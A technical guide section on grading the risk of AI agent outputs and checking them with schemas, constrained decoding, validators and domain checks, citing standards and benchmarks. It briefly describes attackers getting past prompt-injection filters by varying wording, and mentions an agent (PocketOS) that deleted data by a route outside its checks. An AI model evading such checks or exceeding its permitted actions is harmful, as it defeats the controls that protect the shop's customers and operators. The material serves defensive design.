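Testing can put an upper limit on *p*, but a low limit takes a lot of tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one output in 10,000 is harmful, a developer needs about 30,000 independent test outputs, none of them harmful. The result holds only for the system tested. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, would label each piece of evidence with the exact configuration it came from, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. Replacing the model would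 then invalidate the tests that relied on the old one, but not the tests of an unrelated permission check. Srivastava says that nobody has validated the method.

In *R-BED*, Srivastava splits the expected loss into the chance that the system fails, the chance that the failure still causes harm after the controls have acted, and the average severity of that harm. Multiplying the first two gives *p*. If the shop's model gets 2% of refunds wrong and a limit in the payment service stops nine out of ten of those, *p* is 0.2%. The shop can therefore lower *p* by improving the limit, without changing the model. But Srivastava points out that a system can also do harm when nothing has failed, for example when someone misuses it. An estimate based only on failures will therefore be too low.

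#### Harm that has no price

The formula needs *H* and *c* in the same unit, usually money. Impact levels only rank harms. Level 3 is worse than level 1 but not three times as bad, so putting the level number into the formula would give a meaningless threshold. Srivastava restricts the expected-loss calculation to harms with a real unit, such as dollars or hours of outage. For other harms, *R-BED* allows a developer to estimate the chance of reaching a given level of severity without assigning it a monetary value.

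A developer could then decide, say, to block any call with more than a one in a million chance of a level 3 effect. This doesn't require putting a price on the harm, but it implies one. If a false block costs $2, the threshold only makes sense if the harm would cost about $2 million. This calculation is worth doing because the implied price may be absurd.

#### Rare disasters

An average estimated from past harmful outputs can also mislead when a few losses are enormous. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 harmful outputs cost $20 and the other one costs $1 million. The average loss is about $1,020, and nearly all of it comes from the rare case. A developer who reviews 500 past harmful outputs has a 61% chance of finding only $20 losses, and would then set the threshold at 9% when it should be 0.2%.

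Even the correct average loss may understate the risk to a small company that couldn't survive losing $1 million. *R-BED* separates expected loss from losses under bad conditions (stressed losses) and losses in extreme outcomes (tail losses).

#### Attackers

A developer who measures *p* on ordinary traffic learns very little about *p* under attack. Suppose a filter stops 99% of prompt injection attempts. If each wording has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 wordings has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better. Attackers also pick their targets, so they will aim for the outputs with the largest *H*.

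This makes some checks much more trustworthy than others with the same measured error rate. *Where Does MCP Security End?* (2026) sorts defenses for tools that use the Model Context Protocol by how much confidence a correct implementation deserves:

- High confidence goes to deterministic controls, such as a login system that rejects expired tokens.
- Medium confidence goes to controls that are reliable only within one server. A server's log can record everything that happens there but can't follow an attack across several servers.
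- Low confidence goes to controls that depend on filtering or on the model's behavior, such as cleaning up output to prevent prompt injection.

According to the paper, confidence in the filter would stay low even if the developer built it well, because the limit is structural. An attacker can get past the filter without exploiting a bug, by finding words that its rules don't cover. By contrast, if the payment service refuses every refund above $500 that lacks an employee's approval, clever wording alone won't change the result.

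### Fixed minimum checks

A developer who can't estimate *p* reliably or put a number on *H* can still sort outputs into a few levels and set minimum checks for each. The Isle of Man Government's *Artificial intelligence insecure output handling* uses only two classes. It classes drafting text for a person to review as safer, and anything that executes, changes systems, queries databases or sends messages outside the organization as higher risk. An employee can apply this classification without estimating anything, and an auditor can check whether the employee applied it.

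Fixed levels are simple, but they waste effort. Suppose the shop reviews every level 2 action, and one of them is a routine $20 refund with a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves the shop about two cents per refund, but each review costs 50 cents. Fixed levels also treat nearly identical actions differently. If refunds of $500 or more need approval, a $499 refund goes through without it, and someone can avoid approval by splitting a large refund into small ones.

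Fixed levels can also be too lax, because they don't change in response to warning signs. A private note is level 1, but it may deserve a stricter check if the agent writes it just after reading a suspicious email.

It therefore seems best to let the level set the minimum checks and use *p* only to add more. A high risk score can send a level 1 action to a reviewer, but a level 3 action needs approval whatever its score. A bad estimate of *p* can then cause some unnecessary reviews, but it can't remove the approval requirement for the most dangerous actions.

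### Industrial safety levels

Engineers have graded safety equipment by consequence for decades. IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each sets a range for how often the safety function may fail. The table combines figures from *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), slides from the 61508 Association, with hourly rates from the equipment maker Prelectronics.

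| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per million hours, for functions in frequent or constant use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | 1 to 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | 0.1 to 1 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 0.001 to 0.01 |

Suppose the pressure in a boiler becomes dangerous once a year, and the owner will accept an explosion once in 200 years. The shutdown may then fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, or 0.5% of the time, which falls within SIL 2. The owner starts from the harm they can tolerate and works back to how reliable the shutdown must be. A developer can do the same for a check on a model's output.

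Missing only 5% of harmful outputs isn't enough to make a filter "SIL 1". The manufacturer ABB lists three requirements: a low failure rate, equipment architecture that tolerates faults, and meeting standards for how engineers design and implement the function. The failure calculations in the slides are for random hardware failures, such as a valve that sticks, but filters mostly fail in a different way. A filter with fixed rules that misses a certain wording will miss it every time, and an attacker who finds that wording can keep using it.

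Choosing the level also takes judgment. Part 5 of the standard (IEC, 2010, second edition) includes several methods for working out which level a function needs, but describes them as illustrations, not a definitive account.

The standard assigns a SIL to each safety function, so one plant can have functions at several levels. This part of the standard does transfer well to AI agents, because an agent's refunds can go through a stricter check than its calendar notes.

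### The FDA's two questions

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a seven-step framework for AI output that supports regulatory decisions about drugs. The third step rates the model's risk. *FDA Proposes Framework to Assess AI Model Output Credibility* (2025), a legal summary, gives the two factors in the rating. *Model influence* is how much the AI's evidence contributes relative to other evidence, and *decision consequence* is how serious the result of a wrong decision would be. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) notes that drug companies would use the two factors as the axes of a matrix, and that the FDA's examples use ratings of low, medium and high. The higher the risk, the more evidence a company would need that the model is credible.

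IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), a vendor's guide last updated that October, describes the framework as a nonbinding draft that isn't yet for implementation. Companies may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

In the blocking rule, decision consequence corresponds roughly to *H*, and model influence affects *p*. When a person weighs a model's answer against other evidence, some wrong answers do no harm because the person notices the conflict. An action payload has complete influence unless a check intervenes, because the program runs it without comparing it with other evidence. This is a strong reason to check a payload more strictly than an answer with the same content.

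Designers can easily underestimate an answer's influence. Jake Moffatt relied on an answer from Air Canada's chatbot even though it linked to the page with the correct policy. Before rating an answer's influence as low, a designer should find out whether people consult the other evidence available to them.

### OWASP's verification standard

Developers who want a ready-made list of checks can use OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. Version 1.0 contains 191 testable requirements in 12 chapters. For example, the chapter on agents requires that agents' credentials rotate on a defined schedule. Every requirement has a level from 1 to 3, and an organization picks a target level for its whole system. OWASP recommends at least Level 2 for most systems in production.

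The chapter on output control is the most relevant here. The table's examples come from *C07 モデル動作、出力制御、安全保証 (Model Behavior, Output Control & Safety Assurance)*, a Japanese translation of a March 2026 draft that predates version 1.0. OWASP warns that requirement numbers can change between versions, and the wording and levels may have changed too. Anyone who needs to comply should use the released text.

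| Level | Systems it is meant for | Examples from the draft output-control chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All AI applications, including internal tools | Reject output that doesn't match a strict schema; treat output as untrusted; remove personal data before display; get the user's confirmation before high-impact actions |
| 2 | Production systems, customer-facing AI, systems that process personal data | Block answers when confidence falls below a set threshold; block or remove data labelled confidential; stop output from triggering automatic web requests to an attacker; limit which tools an agent can use |
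| 3 | Critical infrastructure, safety-critical AI, regulated industries | Verify high-impact answers by an independent method; require a person's approval or a fresh login for high-risk content; flag claims that the retrieved sources don't support before the user sees them |

The confirmation rule at Level 1 is surprisingly strict. The draft counts writing a file, sending an email and running code as high-impact actions, so even a low-risk internal tool would need confirmation before saving a file. Many file changes are only level 1 on the working scale of impact levels.

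The draft is more lenient about answers. Air Canada's chatbot was customer-facing, so Level 2 would be the natural target for a similar system today. At that level, the system must block low-confidence answers and flag confident claims the model made without looking anything up. The draft doesn't require an independent check of the answer against the airline's fare rules until Level 3. If version 1.0 kept those levels, a chatbot could meet Level 2 and still give a customer the same wrong advice with high confidence. An airline that wants to prevent this should apply the Level 3 check to answers about money.

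#### Grading the system and grading the output

The AISVS level determines which protections the developer has to build into the whole system, and the impact level determines which of those protections a given output has to go through. A shop aiming for AISVS Level 2 could let a summary at impact level 0 through immediately and hold a deletion at impact level 3 for approval.

The standard also has some rules for individual actions. Beard writes in *OWASP AISVS 1.0* that the released chapter on agents requires human approval for high-impact actions, limits on how much an agent can execute, and a way to shut it down. Beard works for LRQA, a company that sells security assurance, and so has a commercial reason to promote the standard, but this claim only describes what the chapter covers. A developer still has to decide which actions count as high-impact. OWASP says AISVS doesn't define a method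 for assessing risk, so it can't replace a grading scale.

A developer who grades only the system has to check every output equally strictly, so checks strict enough for the rare irreversible call would also slow down the harmless ones. Grading only the outputs isn't enough either, because the grader is part of the system. The grades don't protect anything if an agent can edit the grader's rules or reach the database with a token that bypasses the grader. In the PocketOS case, a grader inside the coding tool would have helped only if every route to Railway had gone through it.

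## Enforcing structure with schemas and constrained decoding

The first check on any action payload is whether it has the right structure. Every later check depends on this one. For example, a program can't compare a refund with the shop's limit until it can find the amount. Checking structure also takes little compute, because ordinary code can do it without another model call.

Developers can ask for three different things here:

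- **Text that parses.** The output is valid JSON, a common text format that stores data as named fields. Model providers often call the setting that enforces this "JSON mode".
- **Text that fits a schema.** The JSON also has the fields, types and allowed values that the developer specified. A program called a validator compares the finished text with the schema.
- **Text generated so that it must fit.** While the model writes, the software running it blocks every token (a word or piece of a word) that would break the schema. This is *constrained decoding*.

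The text `{"action": "delete_everything"}` parses perfectly well, so JSON mode alone does very little to limit harm.

### A schema for the shop

Most developers write these rules in JSON Schema, a standard language for describing JSON data. A schema for the shop's refund agent could look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string"},
    "action": {"enum": ["refund", "replace", "escalate"]},
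    "amount": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 100}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "action", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The output `{"order_id": "1182", "action": "refund", "amount": 40}` fits. Each output in the table breaks exactly one rule.

| Rule | Output that breaks it |
|---|---|
| All three fields must be present | `{"order_id": "1182", "action": "refund"}` |
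| The action must be on the list | `{"order_id": "1182", "action": "delete_order", "amount": 0}` |
| The amount must be between 0 and 100 | `{"order_id": "1182", "action": "refund", "amount": 4000}` |
| No other fields | `{"order_id": "1182", "action": "refund", "amount": 40, "approved": true}` |

The last rule is easy to forget because JSON Schema allows extra fields by default. If the payment service reads a field called `approved`, a model that adds that field could skip the approval step.

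### How constrained decoding works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before the pick:

1. Before generation starts, the decoding engine turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which text can follow which.
2. The engine keeps track of the *grammar state*, its current place in those rules. Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, describe this state as a position within the current rule, a stack of places to return to when nested objects close, and a record of earlier choices, such as which fields the model has already written.
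3. From the state, the engine works out the set of permitted tokens, those that leave some way to finish a valid output. This is harder than it sounds because tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols. One token may be two closing braces, which is legal only if the outer object already has all its required fields.
4. The engine masks every other token, which means setting its probability to zero.
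5. It renormalises the rest, dividing each remaining probability by their total so that they add up to 1 again.
6. The software picks a token, the engine updates the state, and the process repeats until the object is complete.

Let *P*(*t*) be the probability the model gives to token *t*, and let *Z* be the total probability of the permitted tokens. The new probability is:

*Q*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) / *Z* if *t* is permitted, and 0 if it isn't

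Suppose the shop's model has written everything up to the value of `action`, and only three tokens have nonzero probability. The schema permits two of them, with probabilities 0.30 and 0.10, so *Z* is 0.40.

| Token | Model's probability | Permitted? | After masking and renormalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| `delete` | 0.60 | No | 0 |
| `refund` | 0.30 | Yes | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |
| `escalate` | 0.10 | Yes | 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25 |

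The deletion is now impossible, but a refund has become very likely, even though the model originally gave it a probability of less than a third. The finished output doesn't show this change. A developer who runs the model on their own servers could log *Z* and send the output for review when it is unusually low.

### Validating afterwards and retrying

The older approach is to let the model write freely, validate the output, and retry if validation fails. This works with any model, and the failures are visible.

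A retry usually includes the failed output and the error message so that the model can correct itself. Matveev (2026), in *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON*, tested such a loop on 21 models, with up to three repair attempts per task. Retries can use many tokens. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, used 37,705 tokens on four tasks and got none right. In JSON mode, it got three-quarters of them right with 4,440 tokens. Matveev's loop also compared each output with the correct answer and asked for a repair whenever they differed. Real systems don't have the correct answer, so their validators can only report that an output breaks the schema.

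Retries work best when failures are random. Collura, Tit and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Within Your Bounds*, had models generate JSON for 100 prompts, ten times each, and discarded whatever didn't parse. About 64% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B parsed. If each attempt had an independent 64% chance of parsing, all ten would fail on about one prompt in 25,000. Instead, all ten failed on eight of the 100 prompts, because some prompts were much harder than others.

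When retries do work, they can give better results than masking. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a language that has only two valid outputs, *aa* and *bb*. Suppose the model gives *a* a 90% chance and *b* a 10% chance at each position. It writes *aa* 81% of the time and *bb* 1% of the time, and the other 18% of its outputs are invalid. Discarding the invalid outputs and retrying produces *aa* 0.81/0.82 of the time, or about 99%. Masking produces *aa* only 90% of the time, because the model picks *b* first 10% of the time and the engine then forces a second *b*. If *aa* is the right answer, masking is more accurate than a single unchecked attempt but less accurate than retrying.

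Code can safely make some repairs without the model, such as removing the Markdown fence that models often put around JSON. Asking a model to reformat a broken output is riskier, because the model can change the values too. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) improved scores by having Claude 3 Haiku fix outputs that didn't parse. But in a related test, converting a free-text answer into a fixed format occasionally introduced new errors.

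Every loop needs a limit, and two or three attempts is probably enough. When the attempts run out, the program should *fail closed*, meaning it blocks the output. For a summary at impact level 0, it could show the staff member the raw text. For a refund, it should take no action and pass the case and the failed outputs to a person. It should not fill in a missing amount with a default or switch to a looser schema, because then the cases where the model failed repeatedly would get the weakest check.

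### Designing the schema to reduce risk

Besides keeping the payment service from crashing, a schema can improve safety, most simply by leaving dangerous actions out of the list of allowed values. This schema leaves out deletion, so the shop's agent can't request a deletion through it, however cleverly an attacker words the planted instruction. The protection fails if the agent can delete things by another route, as the PocketOS agent did.

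The list should always include a harmless way out, such as `escalate`. If `refund` and `replace` were the only options, the engine would force the model to choose one of them even when neither made sense. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but blocked both words, leaving ten substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B still expressed the right sentiment 86% of the time, compared with 95% when it could use the normal labels. A near-synonym is fine for labelling film reviews, but if a model can't choose to delete an order, the nearest permitted action might be to refund it.

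Consequential actions should also require supporting fields. A refund request, for example, could require the order number, the customer's stated reason and the section of the refund policy that applies. These fields don't prove that the refund is justified, but later checks can look them up. SubQ's *Structured outputs*, a model provider's guide for developers, points out that a required field needs a value even when the model has nothing to put in it. SubQ recommends defining a fallback, such as 0 for an amount that doesn't apply. Without a fallback, the model may make something up. For evidence, a better fallback than 0 is an explicit "not found", which the program can treat as a reason to involve a person.

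Free-text fields can remove most of the protection a schema provides. A schema with a single string field called `command` accepts any shell command. Separate fields for the operation and its target are easier to check.

Giving each action its own tool, with a short list of required fields, avoids the conditional rules that one large schema would need, such as requiring certain fields for refunds and others for replacements. Decoding engines often handle such rules badly. Having separate tools also makes it easier to assign each one an impact level.

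### Do constraints harm reasoning?

Tam and colleagues started this debate in 2024 by reporting that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in JSON or a similar format, and that stricter formats generally lowered performance more. Field order explained part of the drop. In a task that involved joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the `answer` field before the `reason` field every time, so it gave an answer before working it out. But JSON mode often matched or beat free text at classification, where it narrowed the choice of answers. Enforcing a full schema on the newer GPT-4o mini lowered its score by about three points on school maths problems and one point on a tracking puzzle, and raised it by three on the last-letter task.

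Both the instruction to use a format and the masking that enforces it can affect the answer. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured these effects separately on six models with downloadable weights. Asking for a format without enforcing it lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6 points. Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost little or nothing from the request alone. But enforcing XML lowered GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on competition maths by 59 points. The model had started writing placeholder text saying that it would solve the problem, instead of solving it.

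Nguyen and colleagues go further and prove that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer under certain conditions. The prompt, the required format and the model's reasoning have to be the same with and without the constraint, and the constraint has to permit the correct answer. The proof is short. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Masking divides each of those by the value of *Z* at that step, so for an answer of *T* tokens:

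*Q*(correct answer) = *P*(correct answer) / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × … × *Z*<sub>*T*</sub>)

*Z* is never above 1, so the result is at least as large as *P*(correct answer). In the shop example, if a refund is correct, masking raises its chance from 30% to 75%. If deleting the order is correct, masking lowers its chance from 60% to zero, because the schema doesn't permit it.

Masking can also raise accuracy by ruling out answers that can't be right. The largest gain of this kind was 17.4 points, for Llama 3 8B on the last-letter task. Requiring valid JSON left the model's accuracy at 53.6%, but also requiring exactly four letters, one for each word in the question, raised it to 71.0%. The length requirement sometimes fixed a copying error, such as writing "oya" after correctly working out the letters o, y, a and a. The gain therefore depended on including a correct fact about the answer in the schema,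 which developers can do only when they know it in advance. Some gains from enforcing format and content together were much larger, but they were due in large part to how outputs were scored. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on school maths in JSON, but almost none of its unconstrained outputs parsed under rules that counted a Markdown fence as a failure.

Two other studies seem to contradict the proof. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three very small models, the kind that could run on a phone. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test with calendar requests, one of these models got 91.5% right when the prompt only asked for JSON and 48.0% when the engine enforced the schema. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as a valid request for 180 minutes when the model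 was asked for a 30-minute meeting.

Masking as the proof describes it can't explain the calendar result. All the unconstrained outputs already fitted the schema, so a mask that blocked only violations would have changed almost nothing in them. The engine may have required spacing or a field order that the schema doesn't, or the prompts or software may have differed. Ray's results don't show which, but the accuracy of another small model, SmolLM2, changed when Ray switched engines, so the software is a plausible cause. SmolLM2 also did better with the schema than without it in the main test.

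Field order can greatly affect accuracy in diffusion models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. Many decoders for these models fix the order of the fields to save computation, since allowing any order for ten required fields means accounting for 1,024 possible sets of fields already written. Cao and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma got 37% of tool calls right with a fixed order and 82% when the decoder allowed any order. The fixed order had excluded valid outputs that the model was much more likely to write.

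Matveev reports the other awkward result. Hermes 4 405B, a large model, got 92.5% of tasks right on the first attempt with plain prompting and 35.0% in JSON mode with the same prompt. This may be because the model normally starts with a Markdown fence, which JSON mode forbids, but Matveev doesn't test this. The drop is weak evidence about large models in general, because most of the 21 models scored about the same either way and Matveev used only four tasks, running each ten times at settings meant to give the same output every time. Hermes also reached 100% after repairs. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

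Nguyen and colleagues seem to be right that masking does little harm by itself. The main danger is a setup that makes the model answer before it has reasoned, or an engine that forbids more than the schema does. Developers can avoid the first problem by letting the model reason in free text and constraining only the final payload. When Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two, but the process used roughly twice as many tokens. They caution that they studied formats used for presentation and that their results may not carry over to tool calls. A developer should therefore test the exact model, engine and schema together, and measure how many payloads are correct as well as how many are valid.

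### Where the guarantee stops

*Structured outputs*, OpenAI's guide to its version of constrained decoding, says developers have "No need to validate or retry incorrectly formatted responses". This may be nearly true for simple schemas and complete responses, but it isn't safe to rely on for an action payload.

Output can still stop halfway, because masking ensures that the text so far could become valid but not that the model will finish before it runs out of tokens. Collura and colleagues tested three popular engines (Guidance, Outlines and XGrammar) with a limit of 120 tokens, which was more than enough for the target outputs. Only 84% to 90% of the final outputs fitted the schema, depending on the engine and model. Raising the limit as high as 4,096 tokens barely helped, apparently because the models kept opening new nested structures and the engines had no way to signal when to start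 closing them.

A newer decoder built by Collura and colleagues estimates how many tokens it would take to finish the output from each state and rules out any path that would exceed the token limit. All of its outputs fitted the schema, but it took about 4 seconds per output with Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.6 seconds for XGrammar. *TruncProof* (Kato and Tarashima, 2026) uses a similar estimate for JSON.

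With an ordinary engine, the program has to check whether the response is complete. Truncated JSON normally fails to parse, so it does no harm unless other code adds the missing brackets. If the output limit cuts off `"amount": 95` after the 9, that repair turns a $95 refund into a valid $9 one.

Engines also don't support all of JSON Schema. Cao and colleagues cite a benchmark of real schemas in which XGrammar declared support for 69% of one difficult set and Guidance for 60%. Their own decoder failed to compile 18.6% of the benchmark's 5,754 schemas, mostly because of unsupported features and sometimes because it ran out of time or memory. Rejected schemas are a nuisance, but the developer finds out about them before deployment.

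It is much worse when an engine accepts a schema and then ignores part of it. Cao and colleagues tested XGrammar for this on 305 schemas that their own decoder had rejected. The schemas used `oneOf`, which requires data to match exactly one of several options, or `allOf`, which requires it to match all of them. XGrammar accepted 298 of them. For 124 of these, the researchers found a complete text that XGrammar allowed but that violated the schema, and a separate validator confirmed every case. One schema explicitly required an object, but XGrammar allowed the bare number 0.

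The researchers picked schemas that were likely to cause trouble, so 124 out of 305 isn't a general error rate. They also fed the texts directly to the engine, and a model might rarely write such texts. But their search was limited, so some of the remaining schemas may have the same problem. An attacker who can influence the model's output has a reason to look for these gaps.

A finished payload therefore needs a validator that shares no code with the decoding engine. The program should first check for errors, refusals and incomplete responses, as SubQ advises. It should then parse the text without guessing at missing parts and validate the result against the original schema, not a version simplified for the engine. Finally, it should pass on the validated object instead of the raw text, which the next program might parse differently. Ray's 180-minute meeting would still get through, because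 only a comparison with the user's request can show that the number is wrong.

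## Checking that a well-formed output is correct

A *domain check* tests a well-formed output against facts and business rules. A schema can require a refund to be a number between 0 and 100, but a program needs information from outside the output, such as the order record, to check that the refund matches what the customer paid. Most domain checks are ordinary code, so they take little compute to run, but someone has to write them for each kind of action.

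### What a domain check does

Suppose the shop's agent proposes a $40 refund on order 1182 for the broken kettle. The payload fits the schema, but it could still be wrong in several ways.

| Check | What the program does | A problem it could find |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Looks up the order | Order 1182 doesn't exist |
| Ownership | Compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer | The order belongs to someone else |
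| Current state | Reads the order's status and history | The shop has already refunded the kettle |
| Ranges and totals | Compares the amount with the price paid | The kettle cost $25 |
| The user's request | Compares the action with what the customer asked for | The customer wanted a replacement |
| Preview | Asks the payment service what the refund would do | The money would go to a closed account |

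Most of these checks are much older than language models. The business software company SAP tells developers to check arguments that depend on each other and the status of business objects, as well as data types and formats. MITRE's similar list for input validation includes prices, quantities, business rules and consistency between fields.

The ownership check works only if the customer's identity comes from the login session. If the model supplies the customer number, an attacker who controls the model's output can supply one that matches the order. Two refund requests that arrive together can also both pass the check before either is paid, so the payment service should check the order and pay the refund in a single step.

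Comparing an action with the user's request is usually the hardest check, because the request is in ordinary language. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email that passes every type check but contains customer data from a different task. Developers can make this easier by collecting important constraints separately. For example, if the customer picks "refund" or "replacement" from a menu, ordinary code can compare the choice with the payload.

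A preview shows the effect of an action before it happens. For example, a program can run a deletion inside a database transaction, count the rows that disappear, and then cancel the transaction. If the user asked to remove one order and the count is 40,000, the program should stop. However, the data can change before the real run, and canceling the transaction doesn't recall an email that the database sent during it. Many services have no preview, but the agent can at least look things up first, such as checking that a new flight has seats before it cancels the old one.

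Whether the shop allows the agent to make a correct refund is a separate question, which policy has to settle.

### OrderBench: valid orders that a kitchen shouldn't make

*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) measures how often well-formed outputs are wrong in a setting simple enough to score exactly. Its test, OrderBench, has 300 restaurant orders and a seven-item menu that lists sizes, allowed changes, allergens and dietary labels. The orders are split evenly among ten categories, including simple orders, orders that remove an ingredient, allergen conflicts and requests for items that aren't on the menu.

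For each order, the model had to produce JSON with a status, the items, the customer's constraints, a question for the customer if necessary, and reasons. The status could be accepted, needs clarification, or rejected for safety. Li wrote the rules for the correct answers by hand, without a model.

Li ran four open models in two modes, for a total of 2,400 calls. In the first mode, the prompt contained the schema as text. In the second, the provider also enforced it. An output counted as a semantic success only if the status, items and constraints were all exactly right. It counted as an unsafe acceptance if the model accepted an order that conflicted with an allergy or diet, or that included something the restaurant doesn't offer.

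| Model | Mode | Fits the schema | Semantic success | Unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | Prompt only | 100% | 83.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Schema enforced | 100% | 81.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Prompt only | 100% | 31.3% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Schema enforced | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompt only | 68.7% | 31.7% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Schema enforced | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
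| Gemma 2 2B | Prompt only | 91.7% | 0% | 45.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Schema enforced | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

Enforcing the schema eliminated structural errors but did very little to improve the content. Unsafe acceptances fell by a statistically significant amount for the two smallest models, by 5.0 points for Llama and 3.3 for Gemma. The small drop in GPT-OSS's semantic success could easily be due to chance.

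Gemma's 41.7% is worse than it looks, because it is a share of all 300 orders, and only 120 of those were in categories the model should have stopped. Li's breakdown by category implies that Gemma accepted at least 117 of those 120.

GPT-OSS's errors would worry a restaurant much less than unsafe acceptances would. With the schema enforced, it got the status wrong in only about four orders, so nearly all its failures were in the details. It succeeded on only 37% of orders with a dietary conflict, but it accepted none unsafely. In most of those failures, it must have correctly held the order but recorded the items or constraints wrongly.

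#### One failed order

A customer wrote, "No dairy for me, add cheese sauce to fries." Qwen3, with the schema enforced, accepted an order for fries with cheese sauce. Here is how a series of checks would treat it:

1. The schema validator passes the order. The status is one of the three allowed values, and every field has the right type.
2. A menu lookup apparently passes it too, since the expected answer was a rejection for safety and not a question about a missing item.
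3. An allergen check looks up what the cheese sauce contains, compares it with the customer's constraints, and finds dairy in both. It stops the order.

Step 3 works only if the program has the constraint. If the program reads constraints only from the model's output and the model has left out "no dairy", the check has nothing to compare the order against, and the order goes through. In OrderBench, 4.7% of the outputs with an enforced schema carried over allergens incorrectly. A restaurant could reduce this risk by storing allergies in the customer's profile or asking about them in a separate form.

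Lookups can't catch every error. Another customer asked for two vegan bowls, one with avocado and one without, but Qwen3 ordered both with avocado. The restaurant sells that combination and it is vegan, so only comparing the order with the customer's words would reveal the mistake. Reading the order back to the customer is probably the simplest way to do that.

OrderBench is a synthetic test with one message per order, a tiny menu, one prompt and one provider. Li also dropped a fifth model whose output often hit the length limit and failed to parse. So the error rates don't estimate how often a real restaurant's system would fail, and they don't cover closed frontier models. But they are good evidence that perfectly structured output can have almost any error rate in its content.

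### How large is the gap on current models?

Larger tests have found the same gap when models copy facts out of documents, a task that resembles filling in the arguments of a tool call. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, gave 21 models a passage, a question and a schema, and compared every value in the answer with a human-checked one. On 5,000 text records, 16 of the models fitted the schema more than 97% of the time. Those models got between 75.4% and 83.0% of the values right. (The paper's discussion gives the bottom of this range as 69.3%, but its results table shows that the model with that score fitted the schema only 85.8% of the time.)

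GPT-5.4's output matched the schema in more than 99.9% of cases, but only 48.6% of its answers were correct in every field. The best model's value accuracy fell to 67.2% on text from scanned documents and 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The scoring required an exact match, so it marked "United States" wrong where the answer key had "American", and marked a correct list wrong if the order differed. The researchers also turned reasoning off wherever they could. Their employer included its own model in the test, although that model didn't come first.

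Enforcing a schema doesn't ensure that the values in the output are correct. In *STAGE* (Ahn, Son and Yu, 2026), a small model, Qwen3-4B, turned reports into JSON. Adding a grammar raised the share of outputs that fitted the schema from 92.1% to 95.2%, but lowered value accuracy from 69.1% to 66.9%. A grammar can rule out badly formed values but can't supply facts the model has missed. Training the model on about 18,500 examples with verified values raised value accuracy to 90.7%. On a set of real business documents, however, the trained model's values were slightly less accurate than the original model's.

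The most recent results for frontier models are better. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on 370 business documents in June and July 2026 and scored them with F1, which penalizes both missing and wrong values. GPT-5.5 scored 93.6% when it worked as a coding agent that could reread the document and check its own results. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% in a similar setup. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had to answer in a single call, scored 87.9% on short documents but only 27.9% on those over 50 pages, mainly because it left out whole records. A truncated list still fits the schema, so a developer should compare the number of records with the document's own count or total.

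The researchers' employer makes LlamaExtract, which came first with 95.6%. Many of the answers treated as correct for the real documents are just values that several AI systems agreed on, so a mistake they all made would count as correct.

People who check well-formed outputs by hand still find many errors. Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026), in *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, corrected 100 drafts that GPT-5 nano had extracted from web pages. Every draft fitted its schema, but the researchers changed 272 of the 858 values (31.7%). GPT-5.6's outputs also fitted the schema every time, but scored 0.595 for content when compared with the corrected values. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.499. These scores measure similarity of wording, so they don't show what share of the values was wrong. The corrected versions also started from GPT-5 nano's drafts, which puts other models at a disadvantage.

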